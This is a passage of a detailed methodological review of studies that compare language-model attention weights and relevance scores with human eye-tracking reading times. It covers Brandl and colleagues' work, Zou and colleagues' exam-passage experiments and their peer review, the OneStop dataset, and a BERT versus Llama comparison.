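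### Nouns, names and unpredictable words

A score can correlate strongly with reading time overall even if it ranks words badly within each part of speech. Suppose half the words in a text are content words, and readers spend longer on each of them than on any function word. A score that only separated the two groups would correlate with reading time at about 0.87.

Something like this seems to have happened with the film reviews. Transformer flow's correlation with reading time was only 0.16 among nouns, 0.16 among verbs and 0.12 among proper nouns. Flow therefore predicts which parts of speech people look at longer much better than it predicts which nouns or verbs they look at longer. The E-Z Reader's correlations varied much less across parts of speech.

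Brandl and colleagues also sorted the words into equal groups by how well the four-word language model predicted them. The transformers matched gaze better for more predictable words. The E-Z Reader's match depended less on predictability, and its correlation was 0.3 to 0.4 even for the least predictable words. On the film reviews, the transformers matched gaze better than the E-Z Reader only for words with a probability above 3%. The two breakdowns probably overlap, since function words tend to be easy to predict and names hard.

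Brandl and colleagues infer from BERT's strong overall results that cognitive models give too little weight to how often words occur together. But the experiment did not fairly test how well the E-Z Reader can use this information. BERT received the whole sentence, including later words, while the E-Z Reader's predictability values reflected at most four preceding words. Predictability values from human guesses or a stronger language model might have improved the E-Z Reader's predictions without any change to the theory.

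### Revealing words one at a time

Brandl and colleagues also tested whether a model needs the words people look at longest to do the task. They hid the words of a sentence from a fine-tuned BERT, then revealed them one by one, from highest-scoring to lowest. After each step, they recorded the probability BERT gave the correct label. The better a ranking picks out useful words, the sooner this probability rises.

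The relevance scores of the two small models gave the best rankings in both tasks, even though they matched human gaze far less well than BERT's flow. For the film reviews, the CNN's ranking favoured adjectives, which often express the verdict, while the other rankings more often began with nouns. Human gaze worked about as well as the E-Z Reader on these reviews. In the relation search, only the small models gave better rankings than human gaze, so readers' gaze did pick out words that mattered for the task. The transformers' flows all performed about equally well. Revealing common words first was worse than choosing words at random.

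The small models also concentrated their scores on fewer words. Brandl and colleagues measured this using entropy, which can be converted into the number of words that would give the same entropy if the total were split evenly among them. For the film reviews, this number was about 11 for human gaze, 12 for BERT's flow and between 4 and 5 for the single-layer model's relevance scores. A completely even distribution would have given 17.

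Brandl and colleagues conclude that human reading is suboptimal for solving these tasks because the habits of ordinary reading constrain it. But the comparison favours the small models, because relevance propagation assigns its scores after a model has processed the entire sentence, while a reader has to look at many of the words to find out which ones matter. Time spent on a word that turns out to be irrelevant may be part of an efficient search.

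## 144 attention heads as predictors of reading time on exam passages

Brandl and colleagues fine-tuned their models only lightly, which left open whether the heads of a thoroughly trained model resemble readers who have a task. Zou and colleagues trained BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa at length on English exam questions, kept all 144 heads separate, and compared them with the gaze of people answering the same questions. In the first and largest of their four experiments, the heads of the pre-trained models together predicted total reading time with a correlation of about 0.5. After the researchers removed the effects of layout, word length, frequency and surprisal, the heads predicted the remaining variation with a correlation of about 0.3. Some of that 0.3 probably still comes from simple properties of the words, because the controls were few and linear.

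### Exam questions and hurried readers

The passages come from RACE, a collection of English reading tests for Chinese middle and high schools. Zou and colleagues chose 800 high-school questions, each with four possible answers and its own passage of 117 to 456 words. They call questions about a cause (200), a fact (200) or an inference (120) local, because these concern details of the passage. They call questions about the theme (100), the best title (100) or the writer's purpose (80) global, because these concern the whole passage.

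The readers were 102 students at Zhejiang University, all native speakers of Chinese with good scores on English tests. Each question had 25 readers. They saw the question first, then had up to two minutes to read the passage before seeing the four options. A correct answer earned a bonus that shrank from 1.5 to 0.5 yuan as they spent longer on the passage, and a wrong answer earned nothing.

This scheme made people hurry. They read 457 words a minute, almost twice the normal speed of native readers, and spent 0.7 minutes on the average passage. They still answered 78% of the questions correctly. The gaze data therefore come from fast, selective reading, unlike the ordinary reading in ZuCo or GECO.

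Readers couldn't answer the questions just by searching the passage for the question's own words. The longest string of words a question shared with its passage averaged 1.8 words. Zou and colleagues also built two simple programs that chose the option whose words were most similar to the passage's, either in spelling or in meaning. The programs got 25.6% and 27.3% of the questions right, while guessing would get 25%.

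### What the models received

The models processed the four options one at a time. Each input consisted of the CLS token, the passage, a separator, the question joined to one option, and another separator. A learned formula turned the final CLS vector into a score for that option, and training raised the score of the correct option relative to the others.

The fine-tuning was much heavier than in Brandl and colleagues' experiment. BERT went through RACE's 87,866 training questions about five times, at ten times the learning rate they had used for BERT-base on film reviews. The three models averaged 37% correct before fine-tuning and 73% after it, close to the human readers' score.

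Zou and colleagues compared gaze with the weights that the CLS token gave to the passage words, taken only from the run that contained the correct option. The models therefore had information that the readers lacked. Suppose the right answer to the Scotland question were "men in kilts". The CLS token could use information about "kilts", while a reader had to read the passage without knowing which sight to look for. This may help fine-tuned heads find the relevant words, but it also makes the model's task less like the reader's.

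### From attention weights to predicted reading times

Suppose the CLS token in one head gives a weight of 0.010 to "token" and 0.006 to "ization". The word "tokenization" then scores 0.016. If the passage's words have a mean score of 0.003 in this head and a standard deviation of 0.004, the word's z-score is

$$\frac{0.016 - 0.003}{0.004} = 3.25$$

The regression combines this head's z-score with those of the other 143 heads to predict the word's average reading time among readers who answered the question correctly, typically about 20 of 25.

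In the reviews that *eLife* published with the article, one reviewer objected that the transformers had 144 predictors while the recurrent network they were compared with had one. Zou and colleagues replied that they had measured predictive power on data held out from the fit. They had also split the data by passage, so no passage had words in both the fitting and the held-out data.

This answers the worry about overfitting, especially since even the smallest question type, with 80 passages of perhaps 300 words, provides about 19,000 words for each fit. The number of predictors also matters because a regression with 144 coefficients can use properties of words that a regression with seven cannot.

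Noise in the gaze data does not explain why predictive power gets no higher than about 0.5. Even if the data from any two hurried readers correlated at only 0.1, a perfect model's predictions would correlate at about 0.83 with the average of 20 readers.

### Predictive power and correct answers

The recurrent network in the comparison was the Stanford Attentive Reader, which builds a vector for each word from the words on both sides of it and weights each word by its similarity to the question. Zou and colleagues also tested how well a word's similarity to the question's words predicts reading time.

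| Model | Questions answered correctly | Predictive power for reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent reader | 47.6% | about 0.1 |
| Word matching (spelling, meaning) | 25.6%, 27.3% | about 0.2 |
| Transformers with random weights | chance | about 0.3 |
| Pre-trained transformers | 37.1% | about 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned transformers | 73% | higher than pre-trained for local questions, no gain for global ones |
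| Fine-tuned transformers, plain average of all heads | 73% | 0.3 |

Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation each model explains: about 1% for the recurrent reader, 9% for random weights and 25% for the pre-trained models.

Zou and colleagues interpret the results as supporting the idea that people distribute their attention to do well at the task. They add that simpler models that fail to explain human performance also fail to predict human attention. But in the table, models that answer more questions correctly don't consistently predict attention better. The recurrent reader answered more questions correctly than the pre-trained transformers but predicted gaze far less well. Transformers with random weights, which cannot answer the questions, also predicted gaze better than it did. The largest increase, from 0.3 to 0.5, came from pre-training, which taught the models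 to predict words from context.

The local questions provide better evidence for an effect of the task. In an earlier draft of the supplement, the gain from fine-tuning was significant for all three local types (p ≤ 0.0002) but for none of the three global types (p > 0.5). *Deep Neural Networks Evolve Human-like Attention Distribution during Reading Comprehension* (Zou and Ding, 2021), the first version of the study, also followed the models through fine-tuning. The match with gaze rose along with the share of correct answers on local questions, but on global questions it started high and did not improve.

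A plausible reason is that the way people read for global questions requires little knowledge of the answer. Readers spent extra time on the beginning of the passage, more so than for local questions, and the words that other people marked as relevant to global questions also tended to be there. A pre-trained model receives the position of every token, so its heads can help predict this pattern before the model is trained on exam questions.

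The supplement plots BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa separately, and Zou and colleagues describe their predictive power as comparable. This is surprising because Bensemann and colleagues found that RoBERTa's first layer matched gaze clearly less well than BERT's. The 144 coefficients may recover information from RoBERTa that is lost when averaging over one layer, though the CLS row and the different readers could also matter. ALBERT reaches this level with only 12 learned heads, because its layers share parameters and the same heads produce all 144 sets of weights by being applied at 12 depths.

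### What random weights already contain

Zou and colleagues added the result for random weights when they revised the article. A reviewer had pointed out that the transformers differed from the recurrent reader in size, training data and scoring, so nobody could tell which difference mattered. In response, they randomised all the parameters and repeated the regression. They take the resulting 0.3 as evidence that the architecture contributes to human-like attention and that training adds to it.

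"Architecture" covers several things here, and some of them have little to do with attention. One is the adding up of word pieces, which gives a split word about twice the weight of a whole one if a random head spreads its attention fairly evenly. Suppose 8% of words are split in two, as in Clark and colleagues' text, and readers look at them longer than at other words by one standard deviation. Counting pieces would then correlate with reading time at

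$$\sqrt{0.08 \times 0.92} \approx 0.27$$

which is nearly the whole of the random models' 0.3. School passages probably contain fewer split words, and the difference in reading time may be smaller. At half a standard deviation, the correlation would be 0.14. The recurrent reader gives each word a single weight, so it gets no such help, and the comparison between the two is less even than it looks.

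Token position can also help a model with random parameters predict reading time. A BERT-type model adds the same position vector to the 20th token of every passage, so each random head weights positions in an arbitrary but fixed pattern. The regression can then use the training passages to find a combination of heads that emphasises the opening lines. Combining 144 arbitrary patterns over 450 positions can reproduce about a third of the variation in any fixed pattern, since 144/450 is 0.32. The real share would be lower, because the words at those positions also affect the attention weights.

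The regression can also fit typical reading times for common words, because a random head treats every occurrence of a word similarly. About a hundred words make up half of ordinary English text, so 144 coefficients can nearly fit a separate average reading time for each.

Pre-training increases the variation in reading time that the attention heads explain by about 16 percentage points, and even this gain includes whatever the models learn about word length, frequency and predictability.

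A second reviewer asked whether gaze and attention weights are the same kind of thing. Readers look longer at a word largely because it takes longer to process, whereas attention in a network selects information. For example, "constitutional" takes time to recognise even if it has no bearing on the question. In reply, Zou and colleagues proposed separate reasons for the agreement: both readers and models should rely on relevant words to answer a question, pre-training makes models sensitive to surprisal, and tokenization gives more weight to long words. They therefore attribute part of the match to ordinary text properties.

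### Removing text properties

To find out how much, Zou and colleagues used their four measures of layout (including paragraph and line numbers) and three of the word itself: length, frequency and surprisal.

The heads predicted reading time better than the layout measures and better than the word measures, in separate comparisons. If each set of measures had a predictive power of 0.35 and the two sets were unrelated, together they would reach about 0.5, as much as the 144 heads of a pre-trained model. The test on the remaining variation is therefore more informative than the ranking. After Zou and colleagues subtracted the reading time predicted by all seven measures together, the heads predicted the remainder with a power of about 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of its variation.

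In the first version of the study, Zou and Ding divided the reading time on each word by the area the word occupied on the screen, which amounts to time per letter because every letter had the same width. With this measure, layout predicted gaze better than the attention heads did on global questions and worse on local ones. In the final article, which uses undivided reading times, the heads predicted better than layout. Long words may explain part of the change, since they both take more time to read and receive more attention, but the researchers also revised other details between versions.

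Dividing by area does not remove the effect of length, either. If readers spend 150 milliseconds on a four-letter word and 260 on an eight-letter word, the times per letter are 37.5 and 32.5 milliseconds. The longer word now has the lower value, so a head that tracks length can still predict these values with a negative coefficient. Results are easier to interpret with the full reading time as the outcome and length as a predictor, as in the final article.

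The third reviewer criticised the measures of frequency and surprisal used as controls. In the version under review, both came from the 100-million-word British National Corpus, and surprisal was calculated with a simple model that uses only the two previous words. The reviewer argued that because BERT was trained on billions of words, its heads could contain better estimates of frequency and surprisal than the controls did, which would inflate the apparent contribution of attention.

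Zou and colleagues replaced both measures, taking frequency from the books and Wikipedia text used in pre-training and surprisal from GPT-2. The new frequencies correlated with the old ones at 0.98. The new surprisal values correlated with the old ones at only 0.59, yet the results were similar. Poor surprisal estimates were therefore not the main reason attention added predictive power. This fits Heilbron and colleagues' finding that surprisal explains less than 1% of the variation in gaze duration beyond other predictors.

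Better measures do not help with nonlinear effects, such as extra time spent only on the first lines of a passage. The four layout measures together may capture some of that pattern, but none of the controls can represent how readers treat particular common words, which even random heads can pick up.

The controls also leave out spillover from the previous word, which may account for some of the 0.3 as well.

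### Removing question relevance

Zou and colleagues next tried to remove the effect of the task. For each passage, at least 26 people chose up to five words they considered important for answering the question. Another person then tried to answer the question from each list alone, and the researchers discarded the list if the answer was wrong. A word's question relevance is the share of the remaining lists that contain it. If 15 of 20 remaining lists include "kilts", its relevance is 0.75.

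The lists of marked words summarized the relevant content well. People who saw only these words answered 75.9% of local questions and 67.6% of global questions correctly, compared with 77.5% and 78.8% for readers who saw whole passages. Question relevance still predicted reading time after the researchers removed the effects of layout and word properties, with readers looking longer at more relevant words.

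When question relevance was also removed, the heads' predictive power for the remainder fell from about 0.3 to about 0.2, or 4% of the variation, but was still significant. A reviewer suspected that this remaining power came from the annotators' five-word limit, because a model could pick up relevant words that they could not mark. Zou and colleagues replied that the pooled lists gave some relevance to an average of 21 words for local questions and 26 for global ones.

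That still leaves more than 250 words in a 300-word passage with a relevance of zero. Readers spent more time on the line with the highest relevance, and a full line on the screen held up to 120 letters, or about 20 words. If they read the whole line more carefully, they also spent more time on its unmarked words, and the relevance score cannot predict that extra time. The question may therefore still account for some of the remaining 0.2.

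### Why 85% of heads can be significant

In response to requests for an analysis of individual readers, Zou and colleagues added a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for some participants reading more slowly and some passages taking longer. The model included the seven text properties, question relevance and question type. When they added BERT's attention weights, more than 85% of the 144 heads (at least 123) contributed significantly. If no head had a real effect, about seven would pass a 5% test by chance.

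This does not mean that 123 heads resemble human gaze. With 25 readers for each of 800 passages of about 300 words, the model had up to six million reading times to work with. The standard error of a correlation is then about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{6{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.0004$$

so a head needs a correlation of only about 0.0008 with the remaining variation to count as significant. Such a head would explain less than one millionth of that variation.

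The model probably also overstates how much evidence there is. It allows for differences between participants and between questions, but not for differences between individual words. Whatever makes "treaty" slow to read in one passage affects all 25 readers, and the model treats their times as separate pieces of evidence. If two readers' leftover times on the same word correlate at 0.2, the true standard error for a property of that word is larger by a factor of

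$$\sqrt{1 + 24 \times 0.2} \approx 2.4$$

In the same analysis, the recurrent reader's attention was also a statistically significant predictor, although its predictive power was only about 0.1. Most heads in a BERT with random parameters were significant too. Statistical significance here therefore cannot show that a head has learned anything, let alone to attend as people do. The drop to 0.2 for all heads together better indicates how much they contribute.

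### A mixture of heads fitted to gaze

The third reviewer mainly objected to the link between the analysis and the claim about task optimisation. Fine-tuning optimises the heads for answering questions but does not determine how to combine them. The regression chooses the 144 coefficients to fit human reading times. The reviewer therefore argued that the study never derived a single distribution of attention that is optimal for the task, and contrasted it with a 2023 model by Michael Hahn and Frank Keller, which did.

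The reviewer suggested looking for one head, or one fixed combination such as the average, that predicts gaze well. Zou and colleagues reported that the plain average of the fine-tuned heads had a predictive power of 0.3. This was still significantly better than the recurrent reader, which is also a single predictor. But the average explains about 9% of the variation, compared with at least 25% for the fitted combination on local questions. Most of the success on these questions thus depends on coefficients learned from human gaze. Some of the loss may come from averaging, since heads that concentrate their attention on a few words have the largest weights and dominate the average.

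The supplement shows the regression coefficients for individual heads. The weight is spread over many heads in both shallow and deep layers, and no single head dominates. Because the regression divides weight among similar heads, the coefficients do not identify which heads best match gaze. Measuring how well each head predicts reading time on its own would answer that question more directly.

The editors of *eLife* nevertheless rated the evidence "convincing", the third-highest of six grades.

 

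The third reviewer also proposed a harder test. Readers approached local and global questions differently, so models trained on one type should predict the gaze of people answering that type. Zou and colleagues trained the fine-tuned models further on 70% of either their own 520 local questions or their own 280 global ones. The models improved at the task, with the typical probability of the correct option rising from about 0.31 to 0.47 for ALBERT, from 0.34 to 0.38 for BERT and from 0.51 to 0.58 for RoBERTa. Their predictions of reading time did not improve. The researchers think a few hundred questions are too few to change a model already trained on almost 88,000, although people can adapt their reading to a type of question after far fewer.

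## What shallow and deep layers attend to when the reader has a question

The regression on 144 heads shows how well BERT-family models predict reading time, but not what the heads respond to. To find that out, Zou and colleagues ran a second analysis that predicted each head's attention weights from text properties and question relevance, then averaged the results by layer. Text properties predicted attention in the shallow layers, while question relevance predicted attention in the deep layers only after fine-tuning. Readers showed a partly similar shift between first looking at a word and returning to it later, but Zou and colleagues did not test whether any layer predicts a particular stage of reading.

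### Predicting attention from the words

In the second analysis, attention takes the place of reading time as the outcome. For head $h$ in layer $l$, the regression is

$$a_{lh}(w) = c_0 + \sum_k c_k F_k(w) + \varepsilon_w$$

where $a_{lh}(w)$ is the weight the CLS token gives to word $w$, and the $F_k(w)$ are properties of that word. If length and frequency predict a head's weights well, the head is sensitive to text properties. If a head gives its largest weights to "men" and "kilts" when the question is about sights in Scotland, question relevance will predict its weights.

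The text properties were length, frequency, surprisal and position. Position here means a word's place in its sentence and in the passage, plus the number of its sentence, because the models receive no information about lines or paragraphs. The researchers averaged the results over the twelve heads of each layer and then over BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. In their reply to the reviewers, Zou and colleagues describe how the curves change with training:

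| Training | Shallow layers | Deep layers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | Follow text properties | Follow text properties |
| Pre-trained | Follow text properties more closely | Follow text properties less closely, and not question relevance |
| Fine-tuned on exam questions | Still follow text properties | Follow text properties even less, and now question relevance |

In a model with random weights, sensitivity to text properties is not limited to shallow layers. Pre-training creates the difference between shallow and deep layers, and fine-tuning adds sensitivity to the question.

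A layer average can hide differences between its heads. If attention in six heads correlated with word length and attention in the other six correlated with question relevance, the layer would look moderately sensitive to both.

### Why the first layer cannot follow the question

Part of this pattern follows from how the models work. In the first layer, the CLS token's vector encodes only its identity and its position at the start, so its query is the same for every text. Each key depends only on the token and its position. Because the passage comes before the question in the input, changing the question doesn't move the passage's tokens. Replacing the question about Scottish sights with one about the writer's purpose would therefore not change the dot product of the CLS token's query with any passage token's key.

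Softmax divides by a total that includes the question's tokens, so the question could scale all the passage's weights by a common factor. The z-scores that Zou and colleagues use remove this factor, so the first layer's scores cannot depend on the question, however much the model is trained. They can agree with question relevance only through general tendencies, such as relevant words usually being longer and more often content words.

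From the second layer on, the CLS token's vector contains information from the question and the answer option, so its query can change with them. Experiments were needed to determine whether deeper layers do respond to the question.

### How the deep layers change during fine-tuning

Zou and Ding measured the layers throughout fine-tuning, more often at the beginning than towards the end. The first layer barely changed. On local questions, the last layer became more sensitive to question relevance and less sensitive to text properties as the model's accuracy rose. In example passages, BERT's last-layer attention, averaged over its heads, looked much like the map of words that people had marked as relevant.

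The timing suggests that attention to relevant words helps the model answer, but anything that grows steadily during training will correlate with accuracy. A stronger test would be to alter the attention, for instance by making the last layer's attention weights equal, and check whether the model answers fewer questions correctly.

Because the models' input included the correct option, some of the sensitivity to question relevance may also be sensitivity to the answer.

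The supplement plots ALBERT's curves separately, and they have the same shape as those of BERT and RoBERTa. Sensitivity to text properties falls with depth and sensitivity to question relevance rises, for both local and global questions. Zou and Ding had found the trend clearest for local questions, and the way sensitivity shifted from text properties to question relevance varied between the models.

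The result is most informative for ALBERT because its layers share their parameters. If a head's attention tracks word length in the first layer and question relevance in the last, the change must come from the vectors the head receives. Deep layers therefore don't need their own parameters for their attention to track question relevance.

This seems to conflict with Bensemann and colleagues' finding that ALBERT matched gaze equally well in every layer. But they tested the released model, which had no question to answer, and averaged the attention from all tokens instead of using only the attention from the CLS token.

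### First reading and rereading

Zou and colleagues measured the early stage of human reading by gaze duration and the late stage by the number of rereadings. They predicted each measure from screen layout, word properties and relevance to the question.

In Experiment 1, which used 800 questions grouped by type, question relevance had a significantly larger effect on rereading than on gaze duration. The effects of word length, frequency and surprisal were about the same for both measures. Layout had a larger effect on rereading only for global questions, because readers kept returning to the beginning of the passage.

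Zou and colleagues conclude that question relevance affects only how often people reread a word. "Only" is probably too strong, because in an earlier draft of the supplement, question relevance also significantly predicted gaze duration, a measure of the first reading, for both local and global questions (p = 0.002). That is the lowest p-value possible when comparing the real result with 500 shuffled ones ($1/501 \approx 0.002$). It shows that there was an effect on the first reading, but not how large it was. It is safer to conclude that question relevance mainly affects rereading.

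The rereading measure is also incomplete because the researchers excluded words that were not reread. The results therefore reflect how often people returned to a word more than whether they returned at all. A question might well affect both.

### How far the parallel between layers and stages goes

Zou and colleagues draw a parallel between readers and models, in which text properties shape first-pass reading and shallow layers, while question relevance shapes rereading and deep layers. The comparison is fair for question relevance, whose influence grows from first reading to rereading and, in fine-tuned models, from shallow to deep layers.

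In the models, sensitivity to text properties falls with depth, but in readers the effect of word properties did not fall from the first reading to rereading. It was larger in rereading for native speakers answering local questions and for people who read without a question. Readers seem to add attention to the question while keeping their usual response to long, rare and surprising words, whereas the deep layers of a fine-tuned model partly replace sensitivity to text properties with attention to the question.

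The parallel also rests on two separate analyses, one relating word properties to the attention in each layer and the other relating the same properties to each stage of reading. When Zou and colleagues compared attention with gaze directly, they used total reading time, which combines the two stages, and included all layers in the regression together.

To test whether layers correspond to stages of reading, researchers could predict gaze duration and rereading separately from the first few layers and from the last few. If they do correspond, the shallow layers should be better at predicting gaze duration and the deep layers at predicting rereading. Without such a test, the results show that question relevance matters more in the models' deeper layers and at a later stage in people, but not that a deep layer corresponds to rereading.

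### Mixed questions, native readers and no question

Experiments 2 to 4 used 96 of the original 800 questions, 16 of each type, with 20 new readers in each experiment. All the readers except those in Experiment 3 were native speakers of Chinese with good English.

| Experiment | Readers and task | Words per minute | Fine-tuned against pre-trained heads, local questions | Effect of question relevance |
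|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chinese speakers, questions grouped by type | 457 | Fine-tuned better | Strongest |
| 2 | Chinese speakers, question types mixed | 298 | Fine-tuned better (p = 0.003) | Weaker than in 1 |
| 3 | Native English speakers, question types mixed | 506 | Fine-tuned slightly better (p = 0.041) | Weaker than in 2 |
| 4 | Chinese speakers, question shown after the passage | 225 | No difference (p = 0.814) | Not significant |

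For global questions, fine-tuning made no significant difference in any of the four experiments (p > 0.7, from the draft supplement). The third reviewer for *eLife* saw the support for task optimisation in the finding that question relevance and fine-tuning matter only when people know the question. For fine-tuning, that contrast holds only for local questions.

Experiment 2 mixed the question types to test whether readers in Experiment 1 had developed a special way of reading for each type. Readers were slower than in Experiment 1, and layout and word properties predicted their reading times better. They also spent relatively less extra time on the most relevant line, and their time on the opening lines differed less between local and global questions. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence that readers in Experiment 1 had adapted to the type of question. General practice could also have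 contributed, because some sessions in Experiment 1 had 200 questions, more than twice as many as all of Experiment 2.

The native speakers in Experiment 3 read much faster than the Chinese speakers and answered about as many questions correctly. The question still affected where they looked, but less. The passages came from English exams for Chinese pupils, so they were presumably easy for native speakers. Zou and colleagues suggest that skilled readers process such texts too efficiently to need extra time on relevant words, and may prioritize those words through covert attention, which an eye tracker cannot record. They cite earlier research in which a reading goal had less effect when readers had a larger working memory or the topic was familiar.

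In Experiment 4, people had up to 90 seconds to read the passage before they saw the question. They could then reread it for up to 30 seconds, but used about 2.4 seconds on average. The analysis covers the first reading, which Zou and colleagues call general-purpose reading.

Experiment 4 is an essential control because relevant words tend to be long content words, which people might look at longer even without knowing the question. According to the final article, readers did not look significantly longer at relevant words once the analysis accounted for text properties. In the draft supplement, however, question relevance was significant for global questions (p = 0.003), though not for local ones (p = 0.228). Zou and Ding had reported the same split with 18 readers. Words relevant to global questions cluster near the beginning of a passage, where people slow down anyway, which may explain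 the remaining effect. It is therefore well supported only for local questions that the relevance effect disappears.

Experiments 2 and 4 are the best pair for measuring the effect of knowing the question, since they used the same passages and similar readers. But slow reading reduced the bonus in Experiment 2, while in Experiment 4 only the time spent on the second reading counted. This difference in pay may explain some of the difference between reading speeds of 298 and 225 words per minute.

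Zou and colleagues also argue that pre-training on word prediction explains general-purpose reading, while fine-tuning explains reading with a question. But in Experiment 4 the fine-tuned heads predicted reading time as well as the pre-trained ones did. This would be expected if the shallow layers, which fine-tuning barely changes, supply most of the useful information, because the regression can then give the deep heads small coefficients. The result shows that training on exam questions brings no advantage for general-purpose reading, but it does not establish that word prediction is why the heads' attention matches reading time.

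### Why last-layer results vary between studies

The layer curves may explain why researchers disagree about whether last-layer attention matches gaze. Zou and colleagues argue that last-layer attention depends on the task, which has only a weak effect on how long native speakers look at each word. The correlation between last-layer attention and native speakers' gaze will therefore be unstable. Text properties, which the shallower layers capture, reliably affect gaze in every group of readers.

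On this account, the last layer should match readers' attention more closely when they have a demanding task. A 2020 study by Bolotova and colleagues, which Zou and Ding cite, is consistent with this. Participants judged whether a passage was a suitable answer to a question, and BERT's last layer matched their fixation times better than a word-frequency score did.

The account explains some of the other results less well. Zou and colleagues list Sood and colleagues among those who found no meaningful correlation between attention and reading time. But Sood and colleagues did not report a word-by-word correlation, and Bensemann and colleagues later found moderate word-by-word correlations in the same data.

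Hollenstein and Beinborn found low correlations with gaze for BERT's last layer, but they used the model without fine-tuning, so task tuning cannot explain their result either. The curves for pre-trained models offer a better explanation, because they show that before fine-tuning the deep layers are less sensitive to text properties than the shallow ones and not yet sensitive to any question. The deep layers therefore have little in common with gaze, whether or not the reader has a task.

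Last-layer results may therefore vary because a pre-trained last layer follows neither text properties nor the task very closely, and a fine-tuned one follows a task that may hardly affect the reader. Zou and colleagues did not test their explanation directly, but their four experiments would allow it, and the eye-tracking data and code are public. If the explanation is right, the last layer of a fine-tuned model should match gaze best in Experiment 1, less well for the native speakers in Experiment 3, and worst in Experiment 4.

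### Reading with and without a question in OneStop

Researchers can use the 2025 OneStop dataset to study how a question affects a much larger group of native speakers. Berzak and colleagues had 60 readers for each combination of articles and condition. Some participants saw the question before each paragraph, but they saw the answer options only later.

People who knew the question spent 23.1 minutes on the articles, 20% less than the 28.9 minutes the others spent. They had also spent about 3.5 minutes reading the questions beforehand. They still read no more than about 320 words per minute, far below the 506 of the native speakers in Experiment 3. OneStop participants received a flat payment and had no time limit, so their reading is probably closer to how people read outside a laboratory.

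Total time does not show whether readers skipped the irrelevant parts or read everything a little faster. Researchers can study this using the critical span, the stretch of text that contains the information needed to answer the question. It averages 32 words, in paragraphs of about 97 words in the simplified version and 120 in the original. Critical spans mark relevance more coarsely than Zou and colleagues' word-by-word annotations, because every word in the span counts equally.

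*Bridging Information-Seeking Human Gaze and Machine Reading Comprehension* (Malmaud, Levy and Berzak, 2020) used an earlier version of the data, from 269 participants. Zou and colleagues report that adding human reading times to a model's training slightly improved its answers, unlike in Bensemann and colleagues' small experiment on sarcasm.

OneStop also has an advantage that the exam passages lack. Each paragraph comes with three questions, two of which share a critical span or nearly so, while the third depends on a different part of the text. Researchers can therefore compare the time that people spend on the same word under two questions, A and B:

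$$\Delta T_w = T_w(A) - T_w(B)$$

The word has the same length, frequency and position both times, so these properties cannot create a difference by themselves. If a model's CLS weights were converted to z-scores and subtracted in the same way, the result would be exactly zero in the first layer, because that layer cannot respond to the question. Only deeper layers could predict the difference $\Delta T_w$, so this would test much more directly whether they capture the effect of a question on gaze. The results for single words would be noisy, because only ten people read each version of a paragraph after seeing a given question.

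*Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues, June 2026) used OneStop to compare human reading times, layer by layer, with Mamba, a model that has no attention heads. Mamba reads a text word by word and updates a memory, and each of its layers assigns every word a timestep. The larger the timestep, the more the old memory fades and the more the new word contributes.

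In the smaller of two Mamba models, the timesteps of all 24 layers significantly predicted first-pass reading time (gaze duration), though the best layer alone explained only about 4% of the variation. After Yamamoto and colleagues controlled for the length, frequency and position of each word and the two before it, 23 layers still improved the prediction.

The best layer was the eighth of 24. In a second dataset, where participants pressed a key to reveal each word, it was the eighteenth, which explained 18% of the variation. The layer that best matches human reading can thus depend on the texts and on how researchers measure reading time. Yamamoto and colleagues used only the half of OneStop in which people did not know the question, so their results apply to ordinary reading.

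## BERT and Llama on the same sentences, with text properties controlled

Mouratidi and Poesio (2025) compared BERT-base with Llama 3.1-8B, a left-to-right model, on the single sentences of ZuCo. They controlled for text properties, as Zou and colleagues had done with hurried readers of exam passages. BERT matched gaze better than Llama on all three scores they tried. Adding BERT's scores to word frequency, length, class and surprisal also improved predictions of gaze. However, the regression left out sentence length and word position, which could account for much of BERT's gain and some of Llama's weaker results.

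### The models and the gaze measures

Mouratidi and Poesio used data from ZuCo's ordinary reading and relation-search tasks. They began each input with instructions like those the participants had received, followed by the sentence, and did not fine-tune either model. They report no run without instructions, so the effect of the instructions is unknown. It was probably small for BERT's first layer, where Bensemann and colleagues had found a similar match in ordinary reading without instructions.

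The researchers kept five of their seven eye-tracking measures: gaze duration, total reading time, the length of the first fixation, the number of fixations and mean pupil size. They also combined the five into a single number per word using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that preserves the most variation. This number captured 94% of the variation in ordinary reading and 97% in the relation search.

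The table shows correlations averaged over the five measures and their combination.

| Score | BERT, ordinary reading | BERT, relation search | Llama, ordinary reading | Llama, relation search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, best layer | 0.69 (first) | 0.56 (first) | 0.40 (second) | close to ordinary reading |
| Attention flow | 0.74 | 0.62 | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

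Attention flow, which traces attention through all layers, beat BERT's first layer by 0.05 and 0.06. Brandl and colleagues had found almost no advantage from tracing. Mouratidi and Poesio computed flow only to the last token but averaged raw attention over all tokens, so this difference may explain part of the lead.

In ordinary reading, the correlations between BERT's first-layer attention and gaze hardly differed across gaze measures (their standard deviation was 0.02), so even pupil size must have correlated with attention at more than 0.6. That is odd if attention reflects how long people look at a word, because pupil size doesn't measure time. The likely reason is that a skipped word has no pupil size and counts as zero, so the average over twelve readers mostly shows how many of them looked at the word. Much of BERT's match with gaze may therefore come from predicting which words people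 skip. Heilbron and colleagues found that skipping depends overwhelmingly on word length and the distance from the previous fixation.

### Why the match drops in the relation search

BERT's correlations were 0.12 to 0.15 lower when participants were searching for a relation. One possible cause is noise from faster reading, which can be checked using agreement between readers. Ikhwantri (2024), in *Interpreting Reading and Writing Process of Neural Models using Eye-gaze Information*, compared ZuCo's participants in pairs by how often they fixated each word. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.45 in ordinary reading and 0.39 in the relation search. If these values are treated as ordinary correlations, a perfect model could reach a correlation with the average of twelve readers of about 0.95 in ordinary reading and 0.94 in the relation search, so noise explains very little of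 the drop.

Mouratidi and Poesio suggest that people searching for particular words read more selectively, which weakens the usual effects of word frequency. They conclude that pre-training does not prepare either type of model for goal-directed attention. Llama's raw attention predicted readers' gaze almost as well in the relation search as in ordinary reading, and better in some layers. This need not mean that Llama adapted to the task. Its attention followed word frequency and length only weakly to begin with, so its predictions suffered less when those properties mattered less to readers.

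### A disadvantage for words late in the sentence

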